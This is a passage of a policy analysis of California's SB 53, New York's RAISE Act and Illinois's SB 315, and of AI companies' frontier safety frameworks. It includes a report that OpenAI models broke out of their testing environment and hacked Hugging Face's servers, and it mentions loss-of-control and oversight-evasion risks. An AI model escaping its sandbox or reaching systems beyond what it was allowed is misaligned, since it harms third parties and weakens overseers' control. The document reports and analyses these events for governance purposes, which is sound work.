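The legislature knew that the definitions might go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. It must also consider how easy each definition is to apply, whether a company can tell in advance if it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify this, much as the California Report had suggested.

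Under the final law, the department can only recommend changes to the computing threshold, which stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature passes another bill. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the threshold by regulation, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power.

In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need to pass more laws. It did not act at once because it wanted to avoid burdening those companies. The legislature thus conceded Newsom's main point against SB 1047, yet he signed a law that still relies on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and, for its main duties, on company size as well. The most likely explanation is that he minded an imperfect threshold less when misclassifying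 a model would lead to some paperwork rather than a blocked release, as under SB 1047.

The law partly covers models below its threshold of 10^26 training operations if a frontier developer makes them. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving these smaller models, and its whistleblower rules apply to risks from any of their foundation models. A company that has never begun training a model above the threshold has no duties under the law, however dangerous its models are.

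### Why the narrower bill passed

The sponsors of SB 53 were the youth-led group Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups, including The Midas Project, also supported the bill. Anthropic was the only frontier model developer among the supporters listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that, without such a law, competition would give companies growing reasons to cut back their safety programmes, which is roughly what happened to several pause pledges by mid-2026.

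Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. They argued that the law should be based on a model's risk, not its developer's size, and quoted the California Report in support. They also thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. Their first argument was sound but odd for business groups to make, since following it would have put the full duties on more companies.

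Legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably before it reached the governor. The committee's analysis lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, and the table compares the main ones with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the late amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Size test | $100 million computing cost | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue for the main duties |
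| Who can change the computing threshold | A state agency | The Attorney General | The legislature |
| Highest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Incidents to report | Those that increase the risk of critical harm | Some that cause no harm | Mostly those that cause harm |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee gave the same explanation in politer terms, saying that the changes answered opponents' concerns.

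Industry groups still opposed the final version, so lobbying does not fully explain why the bill passed. Newsom had commissioned the report on which Wiener based the bill, so a second veto would have meant rejecting his own experts' general approach. The bill's duties resembled what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did voluntarily, which made it hard to argue that they would ruin the industry. Wiener had also removed the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the large penalties, which were most of what companies feared in SB 1047.

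The loss of audits is probably the most serious change, because the California Report had treated independent checking as half of "trust but verify". The changes to whistleblower protection are nearly as serious. Under the final text, the special protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that break no law. Contractors whom companies hire to test their models by attacking them are not covered either, though they are among the people most likely to find a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) concludes that the law's protections are illusory.

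### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the large developers published frameworks to comply with it. It is hard to tell how much else companies sent to the state, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised figures on incidents until January 2027, nor the Attorney General on whistleblower reports, so the public had no official count of either in the law's first year.

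The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and it did not think this one could. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

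A more serious test followed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of their testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a start-up that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* quotes OpenAI calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". According to Pho, California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

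The law's wording makes that conclusion easy to understand. The hack caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception comes closest, but it applies only if a model deceives its developer and materially increases catastrophic risk, and it exempts tests designed to bring out such behaviour. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the incident. Its definition included a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, but not on the ground that nobody was hurt. Wiener argued afterwards that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

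The California Report had recommended defining incidents narrowly at first, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports. That was sensible, but the legislature made the definition so narrow that it excluded near misses, which are the most important events to learn from.

In August, OpenAI called for the legislature to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

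Newsom also moved back towards ideas he had rejected in 2024. By mid-September he had signed bills on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire, and that AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. But on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. SB 1047 had contained versions of at least three of these.

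*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step but treats basic questions about it as still open in November, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The report recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September without waiting for a new law. He then subpoenaed the company for more information about the security and risks of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, saying its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

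SB 53 would be an awkward basis for such a claim because it does not require any particular safeguard. Under that law, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled the public, or failed to publish or report required information, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

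## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill had its own definition of a frontier model, with a separate test for distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs to gain similar abilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it, and in March 2026 California's definitions replaced New York's. Illinois adopted the same definitions in July 2026 and also required a yearly independent audit, which legislators in the other two states had considered and dropped.

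### New York's own definition

The June bill had two tests for a frontier model, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a client note from the law firm Hunton. A model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, as in SB 1047, or if someone distilled it from a frontier model and spent over $5 million on computing. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate had no $5 million minimum, so a model distilled from a frontier model for a few hundred dollars would also have qualified.

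The bill put duties only on "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine frontier AI laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, suggests that legislators added the distillation test because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, partly because it had supposedly cost only $6 million. But the test would not have covered R1, because a distilled model counted only if the larger model had used more than 10^26 operations, and by the usual estimates no model released by then had done so. DeepSeek would also have needed to spend $100 million on frontier models, enough for about 17 models at $6 million each. In practice the test would mostly have covered the cheaper versions that the biggest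 developers make of their own best models, not low-cost rivals. That would still have been worth doing, since a small model can inherit a dangerous ability from a large one.

### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. The law firm Davis Polk explains that her approval depended on the legislature passing agreed changes, which New York calls chapter amendments. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that the text she signed still had the old definitions, including the distillation test. Descriptions of the law from that winter can therefore be confusing. The National Law Review, for example, combined the new revenue test for companies with the old distillation test for models, although no version of the law had both.

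Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article and moves the effective date to 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after signing, so it was apparently in force for eight days.

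Hochul gave her reasons in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She wrote that the bill would put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The bill's definition was as numerical as California's, so the complaint fits it poorly. The complaint is stronger against the duty not to release a high-risk model, which CSIS found in an earlier version, because someone would have had to decide how much risk was too much. The other stated aim was a common standard with California.

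The wish for a common standard probably mattered more. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the entire bill, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and an Assembly colleague, with a text nearly identical to SB 53. Companies that had softened SB 53 in California therefore got much of the benefit in New York too. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Federal pressure may also have helped, since Trump had issued an order against state AI laws shortly before Hochul signed.

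| | As passed in June 2025 and signed in December | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | Included if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate test |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
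| People killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Under the amended law, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped the test for distillation because they saw that developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, which the test would miss. That is a good argument against such a test, but a simpler explanation for its removal is that Hochul started from California's text, which never had one.

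The amendment narrowed the law for some companies and broadened it for others. A start-up that has spent $150 million training one frontier model and earns $200 million a year was a large developer under the old text and has only the lighter duties under the new one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* refers to this kind of company when it describes the change as a narrowing. But a company with $2 billion in revenue whose 10^26-operation training run cost $90 million had no frontier model under the old text, and it now has the full set of duties. Smaller frontier developers, which previously had no duties, now have to publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents.

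New York's act also gained a category of catastrophe, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The most important provision it lost was the ban on releasing high-risk models. According to CSIS, the initial bill also included independent audits and whistleblower protections. CSIS considers the removal of the whistleblower protections a missed opportunity because they are cheap and effective.

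### What New York kept

New York legislators kept several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The best known is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, a term New York defines the same way California does. A developer must report within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, whereas California allows 15 days.

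Legislators also kept a higher penalty for repeat violations. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final text allows up to $3 million after the first violation. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them.

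The larger difference is that New York has a regulator for frontier AI. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, administers the Act and can write rules to implement it. Without a new law, the office can also consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as follow-up information after an incident, where this would help safety and transparency. It has no express power to change the 10^26 threshold, so changing which models count as frontier would almost certainly take new legislation. The office can recommend updates to the Act in its yearly reports, which begin in January 2028.

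A large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's contacts and offices and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

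### Registration opens

Hochul had announced plans for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) by February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment only in late September, just over three months before the law was due to take effect.

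DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither the statute nor the state's announcement names the companies that must register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them, an inference that is probably correct. The office must publish the names of all companies that file, so New York will soon have an official public list of large frontier developers, which California's law does not provide for.

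The public will learn much less about incidents, because the reports are exempt from New York's public records law. Officials in other states might still see them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

Hochul also said in September that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea that had been out of favour since SB 1047. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills. The office's power to add requirements covers reporting and publication, so mandating a shutdown mechanism would probably take new legislation.

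### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Members of both parties sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California's legislature had been much more divided over SB 1047. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident from the other two laws. Like New York, Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, although CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every year. The Act also includes the same narrow whistleblower protections as California's law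 and prevents cities such as Chicago from making their own frontier AI rules.

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but the company may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

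Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which overstates their scope. The auditor determines whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible. If a framework says only that the company "may consider" pausing development, a company that never pauses can pass. But an auditor who sees the unredacted documents can catch a company that falsely claims to have run a test, which would be very hard to do from its public reports alone.

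Under both laws, companies may be able to meet state requirements by following federal rules. New York's office may let companies satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, provided they send copies to the state. Illinois lets a company satisfy the whole Act by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules include equivalent independent audits.

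### How far the three laws agree

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trigger | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developer trigger for the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large frontier developers | Safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, incident reports, whistleblower channel | As in California, but no whistleblower rules; registration and a share of administrative costs | As in California, plus registration, fees and a yearly independent audit |
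| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Highest penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

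CSIS compares nine documents, including the EU's code of practice and the Seoul pledge, and concludes that policymakers agree on how to govern frontier AI but not on what to govern. Nearly all of the documents call for a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but they vary in which models, companies and harms they cover. The three enacted state laws, however, cover the same models, companies and catastrophes in nearly the same words, and they differ in how the states check on the companies.

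Legislators appear to have copied wording from one another. New York's registration section penalizes operating a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, although the Act defines only frontier models and large frontier developers. The corresponding Illinois section uses the same undefined term in the same place.

CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards SB 53 once California had enacted it. New York is a clear case. Illinois also had an alternative in another bill, HB 3506, which included a test based on a developer's spending on models over the previous year. Michigan's HB 4668, still pending when CSIS wrote, relies on spending alone. It would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on models in total within 12 months. This test fits a company like DeepSeek better than New York's old distillation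 test did, because it counts the cost of all the experiments that led to a cheap final model and applies regardless of how the developer made it.

CSIS also sees state bills shrinking to narrow disclosure rules as they advance. Illinois is an exception, since its audit requirement survived and the House passed the bill with no votes against. It may have helped that the largest developers were already publishing frameworks required in California, so an audit mostly meant having someone check those documents.

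For a company that operates nationwide, the strictest version of each duty matters most. It has to report an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours of learning of it, so California's 15-day deadline makes little practical difference. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The combined penalties are small for a large company. Once all three laws fully apply, a developer that violates its framework a second time could owe up to $7 million across the three states, which is 0.035% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

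John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, approves of the approach. His *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS agrees that the shared measures are a useful base but describes them as the minimum that everyone involved could accept. Its example is Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Another company might have released it. No authority could have required Anthropic to withhold the model, and none of the three state laws changes that.

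CSIS also wants states to be able to designate a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold, as the EU's AI Office can. The states' identical definitions make that gap more serious, because a model or incident that one state's law doesn't cover is likely to fall outside the other two. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face hack to them either. New York's office could perhaps use its rule-making power to require reports of such near misses, although a company might argue in court that this goes beyond what the legislature intended.

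## The term in AI companies' safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but each company sets its own thresholds and chooses the safeguards that go with them. The companies therefore decide much of what "frontier AI" means in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents, a voluntary policy and one written for regulators. One of OpenAI's firmest promises appears only in its voluntary policy.

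### Titles

When METR compared the 12 published frameworks in December 2025, seven had "frontier" in the title. Two companies have since changed their titles, one adding the word and the other dropping it. On 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complied with the new law. It is fairly clear that xAI changed the title to match SB 53, which calls the required document a "frontier AI framework".

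In April 2026, Meta updated its Frontier AI Framework and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it presented in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new title looks mostly cosmetic, since Meta still writes "Frontier AI" throughout the text.

The table lists each document's title and the main dangers it covers. It follows METR's comparison except where a company has published something newer. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

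| Company | Title | Version or date | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
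| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | As of December 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
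| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | As of December 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | As of December 2025 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes, insecure code |
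| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Biological threats, cyberattacks |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | As of December 2025 | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication, biological weapons |

The presence or absence of "frontier" in a safety framework's title is a poor guide to its contents. Cohere's "frontier" framework deals with harms that ordinary models can already cause, and METR found no capability thresholds in it. Magic's and Anthropic's voluntary policies are about severe risks but don't have the word in their titles.

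### Which models the documents cover

Meta's old framework used the Seoul definition, but the scope section of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no definition. xAI (2026) likewise describes its current framework as a policy for its "frontier AI models, such as Grok", with little indication of which other models count.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them and models the EU classifies as general-purpose models with systemic risk. Anthropic hardly needs a definition of "frontier" for its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, because the regular risk reports under version 3.0 (2026) cover every model the company has released to the public, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks.

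| Document | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Meta's old Frontier AI Framework | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | "Frontier AI", with no definition in the scope section |
| xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | "Frontier AI models, such as Grok" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | All public models and the riskiest internal ones |
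| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No dependence on legal compute thresholds |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Models above the legal lines in California and the EU |

The same model can be classified differently under the last two rows. Suppose OpenAI distils a small model using 5 × 10^24 operations, and the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It is below the compute thresholds in both California and the EU, so unless European regulators designate it individually, only OpenAI's voluntary safety framework applies.

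### The structure they share

METR identified nine elements that recur across the frameworks. Most match the steps of the Seoul pledge: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests, safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The rest concern who oversees the process and how each company revises it.

All 12 companies described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. All but Naver had measures to protect model weights. Only seven promised to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, for example by giving it tools and trying different prompts. Without that promise, a company can stay below its own threshold by testing badly. Magic and xAI had thresholds but no such promise, and METR also found that they relied on numerical benchmarks more than most of the others. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but they may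 be much too low if the testers made little effort.

The frameworks differ less in their thresholds for biological weapons than in their titles. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is similar, as is part of Microsoft's "high" level. Microsoft reserves "critical" for models that do more, for instance by making a known weapon much easier for someone with little skill.

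The companies compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If three companies already sell models that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and a fourth builds one that is just as helpful, the fourth model is dangerous compared with the tools of 2021. But it might pass Meta's old test, because the novice could use one of the other three. When the baseline moves as new models are released, each company can point to the others, and the threshold may never apply to anyone. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute", which is a better test.

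### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), this made Anthropic the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said it would use the framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and keep the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice.

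In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas under SB 53 an incident with 51 deaths is enough. Anthropic notes this difference in the policy and addresses the statutory meaning in its compliance documents.

OpenAI followed with the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the fuller safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

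Both California and the EU let companies choose their own thresholds, but the EU's code is stricter. The passages METR quotes require a signatory's tiers for each systemic risk to include at least one that the model has not reached. This is sensible, because a company whose models have passed all its thresholds has none left to watch for.

These requirements seem to have improved xAI's text. Its August 2025 framework covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and METR found no condition for halting development in it. The June 2026 version covers four risk domains, using terms from the EU's code, and xAI promises to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. But two consecutive sentences about how xAI weighs the remaining risk match, word for word, the document OpenAI had published a month earlier. One of them refers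 to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", though xAI's chapter on risk management doesn't set out any tiers.

Companies writing safety frameworks for regulators can easily end up just filling in a template. METR (2025) offers them a free one, based mainly on the EU's code and secondarily on SB 53. METR says it does not believe the text is state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

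### Biological risk in OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, describe the main danger levels for biology in the same words. "High" in the Preparedness Framework is Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework, and "Critical" is Tier 3. The legal document adds a Tier 1 for models that offer little more than a search engine does, or that give minor help to experts. OpenAI's promises for each level differ more between the two documents.

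| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| The model meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | High | Tier 2 |
| The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat by itself with tools and equipment | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Before release | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | No release if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |
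| During development | Security controls at High; further safeguards at Critical, whatever the plans for release | No safeguard that applies at a particular tier |

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI first runs quick automated tests on a new model. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the next tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and slower evaluations by outsiders, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It then weighs the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, makes recommendations.

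This is a reasonable procedure, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had departed from it. The tiers describe capabilities fairly precisely, but the document never states the "acceptable" level of risk on which the decision to release depends.

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal document, also adds radiological and nuclear risks to the biological and chemical ones tracked in the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 includes these added risks in its definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. Its examples for the upper tiers are all biological or chemical, so the law has formally widened the category but has not produced a usable nuclear threshold.

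If a model still in development reaches the highest level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Such a model might, for example, be able to make a dangerous virus without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. The processes in the Frontier Governance Framework apply to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. That wording does not cover the biological danger of an unreleased model.

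If OpenAI ignored its voluntary promise in this case, California would have trouble penalising it. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the one this rule applies to. California's Attorney General could still argue that OpenAI's wording is too narrow, because the law requires a framework to cover risks from internal use. Misleading public statements about catastrophic risk are also illegal, so OpenAI could be breaking the law if it claimed to be keeping the voluntary promise while breaking it. But both cases would be harder to make than a plain breach of the framework.

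The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 relied on a rule that linked high cyber capabilities to safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, has no such rule, so the same complaint would be much harder to base on it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wrote the framework to avoid another complaint.

There is a fair case for keeping a voluntary policy alongside a compliance framework. If every promise could lead to a fine, company lawyers would cut the ambitious ones, and a voluntary policy lets engineers try rules that may turn out to be mistaken. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Anthropic's post announcing its compliance framework praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months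 later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its best-known promise.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

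Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

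These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but preferred to change the policy early. It said that the alternative, defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, would have undermined the policy's purpose.

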